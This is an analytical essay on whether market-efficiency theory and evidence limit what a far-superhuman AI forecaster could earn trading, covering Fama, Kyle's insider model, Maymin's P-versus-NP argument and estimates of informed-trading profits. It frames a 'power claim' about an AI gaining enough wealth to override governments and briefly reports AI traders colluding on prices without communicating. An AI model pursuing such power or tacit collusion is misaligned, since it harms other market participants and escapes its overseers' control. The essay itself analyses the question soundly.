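# Whether market-efficiency evidence applies to a predictor far beyond human level

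## What market efficiency means and what is in dispute

The efficient-market hypothesis, which is central to financial economics, is the claim that the price of a traded asset, such as a share, already reflects the available information about its value, so nobody can expect to use that information to earn more than a fair return for the risk they take. The mathematician Louis Bachelier argued in 1900 that speculation should be a fair game, with an expected profit of zero, but economists ignored him for sixty years. The modern theory developed to explain why researchers in the 1950s and early 1960s kept finding that share prices moved almost at random. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) gave the hypothesis the form that most later work starts from.

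People who think about very capable AI disagree about what the difficulty of beating markets implies for a predictor far better than any human at judging what companies, currencies and commodities will be worth. Optimists take comfort from that difficulty and conclude that even this predictor would make little money trading. Pessimists reply that everyone who has tried to beat the market so far was human, or used tools that humans had built to work at roughly their own level, so their record cannot show what a much better mind would earn.

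### How trading on a fact uses up the profit

Suppose a drug company's shares sell at $10, and one trader learns that a trial has succeeded and the shares are worth $20. As she buys, she runs out of owners willing to sell at $10 and has to pay $10.50, then $11. If the price rises in a straight line and reaches $20 once she has bought a million shares, she has paid an average of $15 a share and made $5 million. She can't make any more from the news after that because the price already reflects it, and a trader with a thousand times her money would have made the same $5 million.

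She gains even less if she has competitors. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that traders who see a signal of high future value buy on it, which raises the price until it fully reflects the signal. Whoever trades first takes most of the gain, because the price has already moved by the time everyone else trades.

So there is a limit to how much a trader can earn from one fact, and both sides accept it. Much of the disagreement is about how many profitable facts are left for a better predictor to find. A predictor that could work out a new $5 million fact about each of a thousand companies every month would make $5 billion a month, even though trading on each fact would still use it up.

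### Information sets and fair returns

A price can only reflect facts that somebody has, so definitions of efficiency specify an information set, the facts a trader is assumed to have. Fama sorted the research by three such sets.

- **Weak form:** the set contains only past prices. If prices are efficient in this sense, nobody can profit from studying charts.
- **Semi-strong form:** the set contains everything obviously public, such as earnings announcements and stock splits.
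- **Strong form:** the set contains all information, including what a few people hold privately.

A trader who cannot profit from a large set of facts cannot profit from a part of it, so the strong form implies the semi-strong and the semi-strong implies the weak. The weaker forms do not imply the stronger ones, because prices could fully reflect their own history and still allow large profits for anyone who read the company accounts properly.

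Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms. The strong form had already failed by 1970, because specialists on the New York Stock Exchange profited from seeing unfilled orders hidden from others, and company officers sometimes knew things about their firms that other investors did not. He called the full hypothesis "an extreme null hypothesis" and treated it as a benchmark that he did not expect to be literally true.

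The three forms sort traders by the information they have, not by how well they reason from it, which is what matters for a superhuman predictor. Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets* partly addresses this by contrasting market data, which cost almost nothing to observe, with public facts about a business, which reach the price only after skilled analysis. Two analysts can learn very different things from the same annual report. Fama also allowed for differences in skill. He wrote that disagreement among investors does not make a market inefficient unless some of them "can consistently make better evaluations of available information" than the price contains. A predictor far beyond human level would be such an investor, provided that it is possible to improve on the evaluations already in the price.

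A little notation helps. Write Φ for the information set, r for an asset's return over the next period, and f for the return that would be fair pay for its risk. The excess return is r − f, and the market is efficient with respect to Φ when

E(r − f | Φ) = 0

The condition means that someone who knows everything in Φ should expect zero excess return on whatever she buys. Prices may still swing wildly and turn out badly wrong. The condition rules out only errors whose average direction she could have predicted from Φ.

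The E in that line stands for a mathematically correct expectation, with no limit on the reasoning used to compute it. Read literally, even the weak form implies that no intelligence could profit from past prices. Nobody has tested a claim that strong. Researchers tested particular trading rules and particular groups of investors, all at a human level of ability, and the dispute is over whether their results also hold for an expectation computed with unlimited reasoning.

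In 1978 the economist Michael Jensen gave a more practical definition, which Frahm (2013) quotes in *A Modern Approach to the Efficient-Market Hypothesis*. A market is efficient with respect to an information set if it is "impossible to make economic profits by trading on the basis of" that set, where economic profits are returns adjusted for risk and net of all costs. Under this definition, efficiency depends on what a trader can earn rather than on what information prices contain. Fama's 1970 review gives an example. Daily share prices showed a slight tendency to keep moving in the same direction, but this was not an inefficiency by Jensen's definition, because a rule that exploited it had to trade so often that even the minimum fees of floor traders would have wiped out the profit.

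Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, preferred Jensen's version as economically sensible: prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on it no longer exceeds the cost. But that cost depends on who is acting. A team of analysts may need a week to analyze a bank's accounts, while a machine might do it for a few cents, so a price that is efficient by Jensen's standard for the team need not be efficient for the machine. Later theorists wrote this dependence into the definition. *Pricing and Valuation under the Real-World Measure* (2013) gives Jensen's definition alongside a longer one that lists the available forecasting models and search technologies as well as the information.

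### The joint-hypothesis problem

To test whether an investor earned an excess return, a researcher needs a model of how markets pay for risk, so that she can estimate what a fair return would have been. If the test fails, either the market is inefficient or the model is wrong, and she cannot tell which from the data. This joint-hypothesis problem is why Fama wrote in 1991 that "market efficiency per se is not testable."

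Fama's main example is the predictability of stock returns. Only a small part of the variation in daily, weekly and monthly returns is predictable, but some estimates put the predictable part as high as 40% for returns over two to ten years. One explanation is that prices move away from value and later return to it, in which case a patient trader could profit from the mispricing. The other is that investors demand a higher return for bearing risk at some times than at others, so the predictable part is the fair return rising and falling. Fama leaned towards the second explanation, but added that the tests did not establish it and probably never could.

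The problem makes efficiency hard to confirm as well as to refute. Frahm points out that a failure to reject efficiency does not confirm it, since the data may be too weak to expose a false model. Decades of tests that "support" efficiency are therefore compatible with a good deal of mispricing, meaning gaps between prices and the best estimate of value that the available facts allow.

This problem matters less for a superhuman predictor than for human investors, at least if the predictor's profits are large. No sensible account of risk makes 2% a day a fair return, since that rate would multiply money about 147 times in a trading year. The problem is more serious for modest gains of a few percentage points a year, which are mostly what the records of human investors show.

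### The optimist argument and the step that pessimists reject

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the optimist argument runs like this:

1. Professional investors have money, training and every incentive to beat the market, and after costs they rarely do.
2. So prices are already close to the best prediction that anyone could make from obtainable facts.
3. So a much better predictor could improve on prices only slightly.
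4. So it would gain little money by trading.

The first premise has solid support. Fama's 1970 review reports Jensen's study of 115 mutual funds from 1955 to 1964. Jensen compared each fund with a mixture of a stock index and a riskless asset with the same overall risk as the fund. After all charges, 89 of the funds did worse than their mixtures, and the average investor ended up with about 15% less money than the mixture would have provided. When Jensen added back every expense he could estimate, the average gap was effectively zero, at 0.09%.

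Pessimists accept this but reject the step from the first line to the second. Professionals could fail to beat the market because prices are close to the limit of prediction, or because professionals are so closely matched that by the time one of them sees an error, another has already traded it away. In the second case, the fund record measures the differences between professionals and does not show the size of the headroom, meaning the gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible. Jensen limited his conclusion to "the extensive subset of information available to these analysts," but the second line of the argument omits that limit.

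I think the pessimists are plainly right about the logic, if not yet about the world.

 

Even if fund managers' results don't show that prices are near the limit of what can be predicted, prices may still be near it for other reasons. To show that they are, optimists need separate evidence about irreducible error, the part of an outcome that no forecaster could predict from obtainable data, while pessimists need separate evidence that there is room to predict better than prices do.

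The last step of the argument is also weak, because the value of a better prediction depends on how someone can trade on it. A slight improvement can be worth a great deal to someone who applies it to thousands of assets with borrowed money, while even a large improvement can be worth nothing if there is no way to bet on it.

### Relative efficiency

The pessimist objection is usually called "relative efficiency", a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested in his online book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) as a better name for market efficiency. He described an efficient market as one whose average price movement *you* cannot predict. A market is efficient relative to a particular observer if that observer cannot predict its errors, though a better observer might. On this account the stock market is efficient relative to nearly everybody, perhaps not relative to the best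 hedge fund managers or company insiders, and not relative to a superintelligence.

His example is a superintelligence estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The estimate will not be exactly right, because no instrument can measure the Sun's mass that precisely. But it would be a mistake to expect the estimate to be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light and the superintelligence may have overlooked that. It will already have taken into account any such reason we can think of. We know the estimate is off but not in which direction, and most people are in the same position with the price of a well-traded share.

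The example reappears in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, with advanced aliens in place of the superintelligence. The supplement's page *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* also gives a more exact definition, in which Alice is "epistemically efficient" relative to Bob in a domain if Bob cannot predict any of the ways her probabilities are mistaken. A modest advantage in skill is not enough, because a slightly stronger chess player still makes blunders that the weaker one correctly recognizes. The gap must be wide enough that when Alice appears to err, Bob does better to doubt his own judgment.

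Yudkowsky and Soares offer the stock market as a real example of something that predicts better than almost any person. They imagine an uncle who buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he likes Super Mario, overlooking that the sellers also know about the game. If the financial world really had missed Super Mario and the shares stood at a dollar, the first hedge fund to find out would push the price up by buying. They conclude that one piece of knowledge does not yield unlimited money, since trading on it corrects the price. They also mention friends who made good money by foreseeing how the COVID lockdowns would affect share prices, so markets are not perfectly efficient even relative to humans.

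The relative reading also appears outside discussions of AI risk. *Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2024), which draws on information theory, calls a market efficient for a given participant when none of the information he has helps him earn above-market returns. The same market can then be efficient for one participant and not for another, and it can even be efficient for someone merely because the data arrive faster than he can process them.

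We cannot tell from this definition how much better than the market a superintelligence would do. The hydrogen example illustrates the optimists' best point, because the machine misses the exact number for lack of a measurement that no amount of thought can replace. If most of the error in share prices also comes from missing measurements, a market could be inefficient relative to a superintelligence and the superintelligence could still gain little from it.

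### Three claims that the debate merges

"You can't beat the market" can mean at least three things:

- **The prediction claim:** nobody can predict prices better than the market does.
- **The profit claim:** nobody can profit from predicting them better.
- **The power claim:** nobody can profit enough to gain decisive power, in the sense of enough wealth to override what governments and rival firms would otherwise do.

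Yudkowsky's 2017 book describes a case where the prediction claim fails and the profit claim holds. In an imaginary boom town, 20,000 buyers believe that house prices can only rise, and they bid for the 10,000 houses for sale. Professional investors can see that prices will fall. But they cannot borrow a particular house, sell it and buy it back later, as they could with a share, so their knowledge earns them nothing and the price stays too high.

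Profit without power is easier to imagine, since many hedge funds are rich without governing anyone. But high returns are hard to sustain as an account grows. At the 2% a day from earlier, $1 million would grow to about $147 million after one year, $21.6 billion after two and $3.2 trillion after three. Long before the end of the third year, the trader's orders would be so large that they moved every price against her. High returns on a small account are therefore weak evidence about what the same skill could earn on a very large one.

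Jensen defended the profit claim for professional fund managers of his day. Fama defended it for public information but conceded that it fails for insiders. Yudkowsky and Soares accept both the profit claim and the prediction claim for most people and most stocks, but reject the prediction claim for a superintelligence.

The economist Robert Shiller thinks market prices are inaccurate even by human standards. Shiller (2015), in the World Economic Forum's *What is the financial singularity, and will it ever happen?*, imagined a day when computers have priced every asset correctly and judged real markets to be "nowhere close to it," because stories and crowd emotion drive them. That would leave a better predictor plenty of room to profit, but it would have to forecast the crowd's behavior, not just know the companies' true value. Barucca and Morone (2025), in *How low-cost AI universal approximators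 reshape market efficiency*, expect low-cost AI models to spread advanced trading strategies and make it harder for weaker traders to profit. This hypothesis is theoretical and untested, but if it is right, a superhuman predictor would compete against other machines, and its lead over the next-best system would matter more than its lead over humans.

The strongest optimist position, that even a vastly superior forecaster could make little money from markets, is hard to find in print. None of the economists above defends it. The closest published arguments concern prediction in general. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016) for the view that a complex environment limits predictability and therefore intelligence; Lawrence argues that uncertainty grows quickly as one forecasts further ahead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash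 Kapoor make a similar argument from irreducible error, and Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that superior intelligence brings a large advantage in long-range planning. A forum post, *We shouldn’t fear superintelligence because it already exists*, calls markets superintelligent, but it measures intelligence by the output of goods and services, which has no bearing on whether anyone can predict prices better than the market does. Optimists in online discussions usually make the milder claim that the machine would profit at first, but its own trades would then shrink the opportunity.

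The evidence is spread unevenly over the three claims. Forecasting contests between people and machines test the prediction claim, as do studies of mispricings that lasted for years. Fund records test the profit claim for human-level investors, and the records of insiders and others who had the news early test it for people who did know more than the market. Trials of AI systems that read company reports fall somewhere between prediction and profit, because most are back-tests, which apply a trading rule to past data without having to find anyone to trade with. Hardly anything tests the power claim directly, so the argument about it has to rest on theory about how much an informed trader can extract and on the largest profits anyone has made so far.

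## Theory of efficiency relative to information and computing power

Economists were tying efficiency to traders' abilities more than a decade before Yudkowsky named the idea. Timmermann and Granger (2004), in *Efficient market hypothesis and forecasting*, argued that testing whether a market was efficient requires first specifying which forecasting models existed at the time and what search technology investors had, meaning the methods and computers for picking the best model. The test also requires specifying what information investors had in real time, how the market paid for risk, and what it cost to trade. This in effect applies Jensen's definition to a particular date, so that a market was efficient if no model available then, chosen with the technology available then, would have earned a profit after risk and costs.

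Market efficiency can be defined relative to the information and computing power available at the time. By this definition, if a researcher today runs a neural network over share prices from 1960 and finds a rule that would have made a fortune, she has not shown that the 1960 market was inefficient, because nobody in 1960 had the network. Likewise, if today's market is efficient, it is efficient relative to today's models, and not necessarily relative to a model that nobody has built yet.

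Forecasters also change what they forecast. Timmermann and Granger expected a stable pattern to "self-destruct when discovered by a large number of investors", because those investors' trades move the price. Returns can still be predictable between a pattern's first discovery and its general use. Barucca and Morone expect cheap AI to spread. In their account, a trader with more information and better models than the rest of the market would easily find profitable strategies at first. Eventually not even AI models could find a profitable rule, and traders would compete mainly on how fast they took in new information.

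Barucca and Morone also describe a contest that the *Financial Times* ran in 1997. Entrants picked a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won. If everyone reasons perfectly, everyone picks 0. Many entrants worked that out and lost, because the average was 18.9 and the winning number was 13. The best answer depended on how well the other entrants reasoned, just as the best trade depends on how well other traders reason.

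### A market that only a longer memory can beat

*A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) uses a small model to prove that whether a market is efficient can depend on traders' computing resources. It defines a market as efficient with respect to a given amount of a resource, such as time or memory, if no strategy limited to that amount can make a profit.

The model market has one good, whose daily returns follow a pattern that repeats forever. A trader with a memory of *m* days sees only the last *m* returns, and she can either guess whether the price will rise or fall next or stay out. She gains a point for each right guess and loses one for each wrong one, and trading is free.

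The following eight-day pattern is not in their paper but fits their definition:

down, down, down, up, down, up, up, up

A trader who remembers only the last two days and has just seen two falls cannot tell where she is in the cycle, so she doesn't know whether a third fall or a rise comes next. The table shows that she has the same problem after every other two-day pattern.

| Last two days | Next day, if the day before them was down | Next day, if the day before them was up |
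|---|---|---|
| down, down | up | down |
| down, up | down | up |
| up, down | up | down |
| up, up | up | down |

Each row contains one rise and one fall, so every two-day rule scores zero over the cycle, and the prices look random to a trader who remembers only two days. A trader who remembers one more day knows which column she is in and predicts all eight moves correctly.

Hasanhodzic and colleagues use coin tosses to prove that for every *m* there is a market that is efficient for traders with *m* days of memory and inefficient for those with *m* + 1. When *m* is two, independent tosses determine whether the market rises or falls on the first three days of each four-day block. On the fourth day, it rises if the number of falls was even and otherwise falls. A trader with two days of memory can't exploit this pattern, while a trader with three days predicts every fourth day correctly and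 breaks even on the others. The same construction works for any length of memory.

This is the pessimist objection in mathematical form. But a market in which every day is a fair coin toss is efficient for traders with any length of memory, so a two-day trader would break even there too. She cannot tell from her record which of the two markets she is in.

The model then lets trades move prices. A trader who expects a fall sells before it and buys back afterwards, which reduces the fall by one unit. If the price rises instead, her buying back adds one unit to the rise. Correct guesses therefore gradually remove a pattern, while wrong guesses enlarge it, sometimes into a bubble. In one run, a random 20-day pattern became a bubble after 16 rounds of trading by the best three-day rules.

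Traders with short memories can create profits for traders with long ones. Hasanhodzic and colleagues describe a market with two stretches that look alike to a long-memory trader but end in opposite moves, so she cannot profit from the endings. A short-memory trader goes first and can exploit only one of the stretches, where her trades reduce a move of 30 units to 29. This difference lets the long-memory trader tell the stretches apart, which raises her score per cycle from 2 to 4. If another long-memory trader had gone first, her trades would have reduced the moves in both stretches equally, and the second trader's score would have stayed at 2.

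The model refutes the assumption that when weaker traders have nothing left to gain, a stronger one has nothing left to gain either. It does not estimate real profits, because the score counts correct guesses rather than money, the traders take turns, and the pattern repeats forever, so anyone who finds it can rely on it.

### Maymin's argument from P and NP

In *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, the finance researcher Philip Maymin (2010) put the limit on computing time instead of memory. He connected weak-form efficiency to whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the set of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly. If P equals NP, every problem whose answers are quick to check is also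 quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP.

Suppose an investor wants to know whether any rule based on past prices would have earned more than K, a profit threshold high enough to allow for luck, costs and a fair return for risk. Checking one rule takes a single pass through the data. But if the investor can own the asset, bet against it or stay out on each of *n* days, there are 3ⁿ rules to check. For a year of 250 trading days, that number has 120 digits.

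Most of those rules are useless. For example, one happened to own the asset on exactly the days it rose. Maymin therefore narrowed the search to rules that respond in a fixed way to the last *t* price moves. He acknowledged that this search is easy with a single asset. The investor lists each sequence of *t* moves, adds up the returns that followed it, and buys after the sequences with a positive total.

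The difficulty returns when she has many assets to choose from and limited money, because she must then pick a set of purchases that fits her budget and still earns more than K. This is the knapsack problem, which is among the hardest in NP because a fast method for solving it exactly would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Maymin concluded that if P does not equal NP, the search will need more computing power than the world has as price histories lengthen, and profitable patterns will remain in the data, but if P equals NP, investors can find all the patterns and trade on them until they disappear.

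For the converse, Maymin described how to make an efficient market solve a logic puzzle. A condition such as "A or B or not C" becomes a linked order to buy share A, buy share B or sell share C, and filling any one part cancels the other two. An investor places one such order for each condition. If some way of filling them all guarantees a profit, Maymin argued, an efficient market will find it and so solve the puzzle.

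One objection to this proof is that no exchange offered three-way orders across different shares when Maymin wrote, as he acknowledged. A more serious objection is that weak-form efficiency, as economists use the term, does not imply that the market will solve within a fixed time any puzzle an investor submits.

The other half of the proof requires the investor to find the exact best set of purchases and to buy each item whole or not at all. If she can buy part of an item, she can rank the opportunities by profit per dollar and work down the list. Even if she must buy items whole, standard methods quickly find a set that earns at least 99% of the maximum profit in this knapsack version of Maymin's problem. His objection to approximations, that the few strategies they miss may be the valuable ones, therefore concerns at most 1% of the profit here. Maymin also has to assume that investors test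 rules with ever longer lookbacks as the data grow, because otherwise the number of patterns to check stops growing.

If a problem is hard in general, some price histories must be hard to search, but real ones may not be among them. In a companion paper about price-fixing, *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP*, Maymin (2026) adds an assumption that the hard cases are the ones that arise in the market, and says that it is strictly stronger than P ≠ NP. The 2010 proof contains no such assumption.

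An economist who prefers Jensen's definition can object that a pattern too expensive to find is not an inefficiency. Maymin replied that students and hobbyists search for free, so even by that standard prices should reflect everything in past prices. This is hard to reconcile with his premise that the search is too large for everybody's computers combined, because the search is just as large when the searchers are unpaid.

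His evidence from real prices is thin. He predicted that more data would leave more undiscovered patterns, and tested this on momentum, which means buying shares that have recently done well and selling those that have done badly. Its average return rose from −6.56% in 1927–1940 to 3.65% in 1941–1965 and 5.10% in 1965–1989, while the main US share database grew from 125,000 monthly entries to 1,753,000. Comparing only three periods, the first of which includes the Great Depression, cannot separate the effect of more data from the effects of everything else that changed.

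Even if the proof is right, it offers a superhuman predictor less than the title suggests, because if P does not equal NP, the predictor has no fast general method either. Each extra day of history triples the number of rules in Maymin's first count, so a computer a million times faster could check every rule for a history only about 13 days longer. To beat the market, a predictor would have to guess well which rules to check.

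*Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) argues that predicting whether a market will reach a given future state is PSPACE-complete, which means at least as hard as anything in NP, and that the computation required can stop traders from extracting anything useful from past prices. It calls this condition computational efficiency. Maymin calls much the same market inefficient, because a profitable pattern exists even though nobody can find it. The 2026 paper's usage is more helpful for asking how much money a predictor could make, provided that "nobody" includes the predictor.

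### Too many clues and too little history

Computing power helps an investor search past data for patterns, but it does not show whether those patterns will continue. In the eight-day market, she can watch the cycle repeat until she is sure of it, but real investors have only one history and thousands of possible signals to test on it.

Martin and Nagel (2022), in *Market efficiency in the age of big data*, worked out what prices look like when investors handle this problem perfectly. Their model has N companies, each with J known characteristics, such as its size or the wording of its reports. Dividends grow according to

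growth = Xg + e

where X is the table of characteristics, g is the list of their true effects, and e is noise. Investors know X but have to learn g from past growth. They reason by Bayes' rule, start from correct beliefs about how large the effects tend to be, and demand no extra pay for risk, so the joint-hypothesis problem does not arise.

When there are nearly as many company characteristics as companies, some will match noise in past data by chance. Investors therefore shrink their estimates of each characteristic's effect towards zero, which reduces the errors from chance matches but makes them underuse real effects. The best amount of shrinkage balances these two errors so that nobody can predict the next return from the data available at the time.

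A researcher who later compares returns with company characteristics sees both errors, because she has data that investors lacked when they set the prices. Martin and Nagel simulated 1,000 companies, with each period representing about ten years. After investors had learned for four periods, a standard test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time detected predictable returns more than 90% of the time when there were over 500 characteristics. A portfolio that used only earlier data to exploit the same predictability earned nothing on average.

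In this model, patterns that seem to predict share returns appear even though no intelligence, however great, could have profited from them with the same data and the same starting beliefs. This removes one argument pessimists might use, that the hundreds of such patterns researchers have published show profits that humans missed.

Martin and Nagel found a similar gap in US shares. Their 238 predictors were each share's monthly returns over most of the previous ten years and the squares of those returns. Over the full sample, a single regression recovered several well-known patterns, including momentum. When they estimated the regression on 20 years of data and applied it to the following month, it predicted much less. It had some success in the early decades and practically none in recent years.

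### Whether a better learner escapes the limit

How much does the shortage of history hide? In the simplest version of the model the characteristics are unrelated to one another, and the predictable part of growth varies as much as the noise does over one period. Investors then give their estimates a weight of

1 / (1 + J/(Nt))

after *t* periods. With 1,000 companies, 500 characteristics and four periods, the weight is 0.89. Someone who was simply told the true effects could predict 10% of the variation in returns, down from 25% after one period. The finance researchers Chen, Kelly and Malamud call this kind of shortfall, between what is predictable and what anyone can learn, a learning gap. A machine with the investors' data and the investors' starting beliefs could not close any of it, because they already draw the best possible conclusions.

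But real investors are not ideal. In Martin and Nagel's model, if investors believe that the effects are smaller than they really are, they shrink their estimates too much, and a portfolio built only on earlier data makes money. The profit grows with the number of characteristics. Martin and Nagel suggest this as one reason their rule worked in the early decades, when investors may have lacked the means to process each share's price history. If so, later methods could have earned profits that investors of that period missed. The profit has since disappeared, which shows that today's investors have caught up with a fairly simple rule based on past returns, but not whether they have caught up with better methods.

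A better learner could also start with better beliefs. Suppose only 50 of the 500 characteristics matter, and a machine knows which ones because it understands how the businesses work. In the simple version above, it could then predict about nine-tenths of what the other investors had missed. Without that knowledge, those investors would need 400 years of history instead of 40 to estimate the effects as accurately.

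So the limit on learning is tighter for some predictors than for others. Price history can be supplemented or replaced by other knowledge, such as engineering, company documents that nobody has turned into numbers, or data from other countries' markets. This is the best reply that pessimists have to Martin and Nagel, though the model does not show how much such knowledge exists or how much of it prices already reflect. A machine that reads more widely also collects more possible clues, each of which can match past returns by chance. It would reach the same limit later, after learning more of what is predictable about returns.

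How much a better learner can use its ability depends on how often a pattern repeats. A year of regular US trading has about 98,000 minutes, so a rule about the next few minutes gets plenty of trials. The US share database that Martin and Nagel used begins in 1926 and covered nine complete decades by the end of their sample. A machine that used those prices to learn how shares behave over ten years would have nine separate periods to study, the same nine available to everyone else.

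## Theory of what a better-informed trader can earn

A trader who knows something the price does not reflect still needs people to trade with, and her own orders move the price against her. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) worked out how much she can earn under these conditions, and most later theory on the question builds on his model.

### One informed trader

Kyle's market has one asset and three kinds of participant. An informed trader knows what the asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to value, such as needing cash. Market makers are dealers who take the other side of everyone's orders, and competition keeps their average profit at zero. They see only the total of all orders, so they can't tell the informed trader's orders from those of noise traders.

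Let *d* be the gap between the asset's true value and its price before trading, S the standard deviation (typical size) of that gap, and U the standard deviation of the noise traders' net order. The informed trader's profit then follows in five steps.

1. Market makers raise the price by λ dollars for each share of net buying, and lower it by the same amount for each share of net selling.
2. Noise orders cancel out on average, so an informed trader who buys *x* shares expects to pay λ*x* more than the starting price. She earns *x*(*d* − λ*x*).
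3. Her profit is largest when *x* = *d*/(2λ), which is the order that closes half the gap. She then earns *d*²/(4λ), or S²/(4λ) on average.
4. Noise traders push the price against themselves whenever they trade, and lose λU² on average. Market makers break even when this loss equals the informed trader's gain, so λ = S/(2U).
5. Putting this λ into step 3 gives an expected profit of ½SU.

Suppose the typical gap is $5 and the typical net order from noise traders is 100,000 shares. The informed trader expects to make half of $5 × 100,000, or $250,000, each round. When the gap is exactly $5, her best order is 100,000 shares, which raises the price by $2.50 and leaves her $2.50 on each share. Buying 150,000 shares would earn her only $187,500, and buying 200,000 would close the gap and earn her nothing.

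Twice as much noise trading would double her profit, because she could hide orders twice as large. With no noise trading, market makers would know that every order came from her, and she would earn nothing.

Kyle also let her split her order into many small ones over the trading day. She buys her first shares cheaply and pays more only for the later ones, and by the end of the day the price has reached the true value. With perfect timing, this exactly doubles her expected profit in the model, to $500,000 in the example.

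### Profit and forecasting skill

Kyle's informed trader has perfect foresight. Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, let her forecast contain errors. Her expected profit in a single round becomes ½ρSU, where ρ is the correlation between her forecast and the gap. In the example, her expected profit is $25,000 at a correlation of 0.1, $125,000 at 0.5 and $250,000 with a perfect forecast.

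A lone trader always earns more with better forecasts, so skill beyond the human level still has value. But perfect foresight earns only ten times as much as a forecast with a correlation of 0.1, which explains just 1% of the variation in the gap (the share explained is ρ²).

Irreducible error lowers the maximum profit further. If obtainable data could explain only half of the variation, the best possible correlation would be about 0.71 and the best possible profit about $177,000.

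How much more a perfect predictor can earn than human traders depends on how accurate human forecasts already are. From the same trades, it can earn only twice as much if the best human forecast has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, but a hundred times as much if the correlation is 0.01. Optimists and pessimists use the same formula but disagree about the correlation of the best human forecast.

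All these figures are for one asset in one round, and a predictor that covers many assets collects a profit on each.

### Rivals with the same knowledge

Competition reduces the profit much faster than forecasting errors do. If N traders all know the true value, their combined profit is

SU × √N / (N + 1)

and each of them gets an equal share. The table applies this to the same example.

| Perfectly informed traders | Combined profit | Profit of each |
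|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 2 | $235,700 | $117,900 |
| 10 | $143,700 | $14,400 |
| 100 | $49,500 | $500 |

A lone trader limits her order because each extra share she buys raises the price she pays for all the others. When she has rivals, they bear part of that cost, so the group buys more than she would alone. Ten traders who see a $5 gap buy only about 31,600 shares each, but together they buy more than three times as many as the lone trader and close ten-elevenths of the gap. Even with perfect foresight, each of the ten earns less than a lone trader whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.1 with the true value.

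Dridi and Germain's formula also covers rivals of unequal skill, as long as their errors are independent. The next table shows a market with one perfect predictor and nine weaker ones.

| Correlation of the nine rivals' forecasts | Perfect predictor's profit | Profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $242,000 | $600 |
| 0.5 | $116,000 | $9,400 |
| 0.9 | $24,800 | $14,200 |
| 1 | $14,400 | $14,400 |

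The predictor is equally good in every row, but its profit falls by a factor of 17 as its rivals catch up, so its lead over the next-best forecasters matters as much as its own skill. Against much weaker rivals, the lead is worth more than the single-trader formula gives. For example, ten traders with correlations of 0.1 earn about $7,600 each. If one of them starts predicting perfectly, its profit rises about 32-fold and the others lose most of theirs.

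Informed traders can all earn less when they all become more accurate. Dridi and Germain found that in a market with at least four equally skilled informed traders, each earns more if their forecasts contain some error. Ten traders whose forecasts have correlations of about 0.47 make $18,600 each, compared with $14,400 if all ten forecast perfectly. Still, each trader's profit always rises with her own accuracy, so none can profit by staying ignorant. Ten firms would therefore each have good reason to rent the same superhuman forecaster, even though all may end up earning less than before.

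Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov (2017), in *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments*, model traders who have different but overlapping information. When many traders share a piece of information, the market behaves almost as if market makers had it and those traders were absent, so only information that few traders have keeps earning a profit. For a superhuman predictor, S is therefore the spread of what remains unknown after the market has absorbed everything that many others can work out. That spread may be much smaller than the spread of the price.

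The same work found that a better-informed trader earns more than a less informed one in the same market, but that a trader may earn less when she knows more, even if the market is otherwise identical. By contrast, *Strategic Informed Trading and the Value of Private Information* (Anthropelos and Robertson, 2024) studies a single insider, whose expected welfare always rises with the precision of her information, as long as she allows for her own effect on prices.

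Rivals may also compete less fiercely than these formulas assume. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that informed AI traders that learn by trial and error can keep their profits above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating. A few superhuman predictors could then keep more of the total than the first table shows. However, Banerjee, Malikov and Prokopev (2025), in *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty*, showed that when informed traders are unsure enough about the amount of noise trading, one trader can expect to earn more under competition than all of them together would earn by colluding.

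### The size of the pool in real markets

The $5 gap and the 100,000 shares are made up. *The Value of Information* (Kadan and Manela, 2026) estimates the real total for US shares from 2003 to 2024. It relies on the fact that when market makers break even, informed traders' gains come from noise traders' losses. A noise trader loses money whenever she buys and her order pushes the price up, or sells and pushes it down. Noise traders' total loss is therefore the price change in each very short interval times their net order, summed over all intervals.

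Nobody can observe which orders are noise, so Kadan and Manela use all orders instead. They can do this because informed traders in these models spread their buying smoothly over time to avoid attracting attention, and their orders therefore add practically nothing to the sum.

Kadan and Manela estimated that informed traders could earn a total of $13,700 per day from the average stock, or $3.5 million a year. Across all US stocks, that came to 0.04% of market value each year. In a $50 trillion market, it would be $20 billion, shared among all informed traders. Investors paid active fund managers about 0.50% of market value in fees over the same period, more than ten times what the managers' information could have earned. Kadan and Manela call this a puzzle, and one interpretation they offer for the small total is that the stock market is highly efficient.

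This estimate supports the optimists, since $20 billion a year is a large business but far too little to overpower a government. However, it covers only the information that traders actually had. Market makers set their prices to protect themselves against today's informed traders. In a market full of better forecasters, each order would move prices more and noise traders would lose more.

In Kyle's model, informed traders' total profit grows in proportion to the correlation ρ. If today's informed traders were together equivalent to one trader with a correlation of 0.1, a lone perfect predictor could earn ten times their present profit, or about $200 billion a year in the same $50 trillion market. Nobody knows the right correlation, and the calculation assumes that noise traders would keep trading despite losing ten times as much. It also leaves out currencies, bonds and commodities, which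 Kadan and Manela did not measure.

### An AI that learns only from prices

*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) directly compares AI traders with human ones. In its theorems the humans have the advantage, and readers could easily take this as evidence that even very capable AI would struggle in markets.

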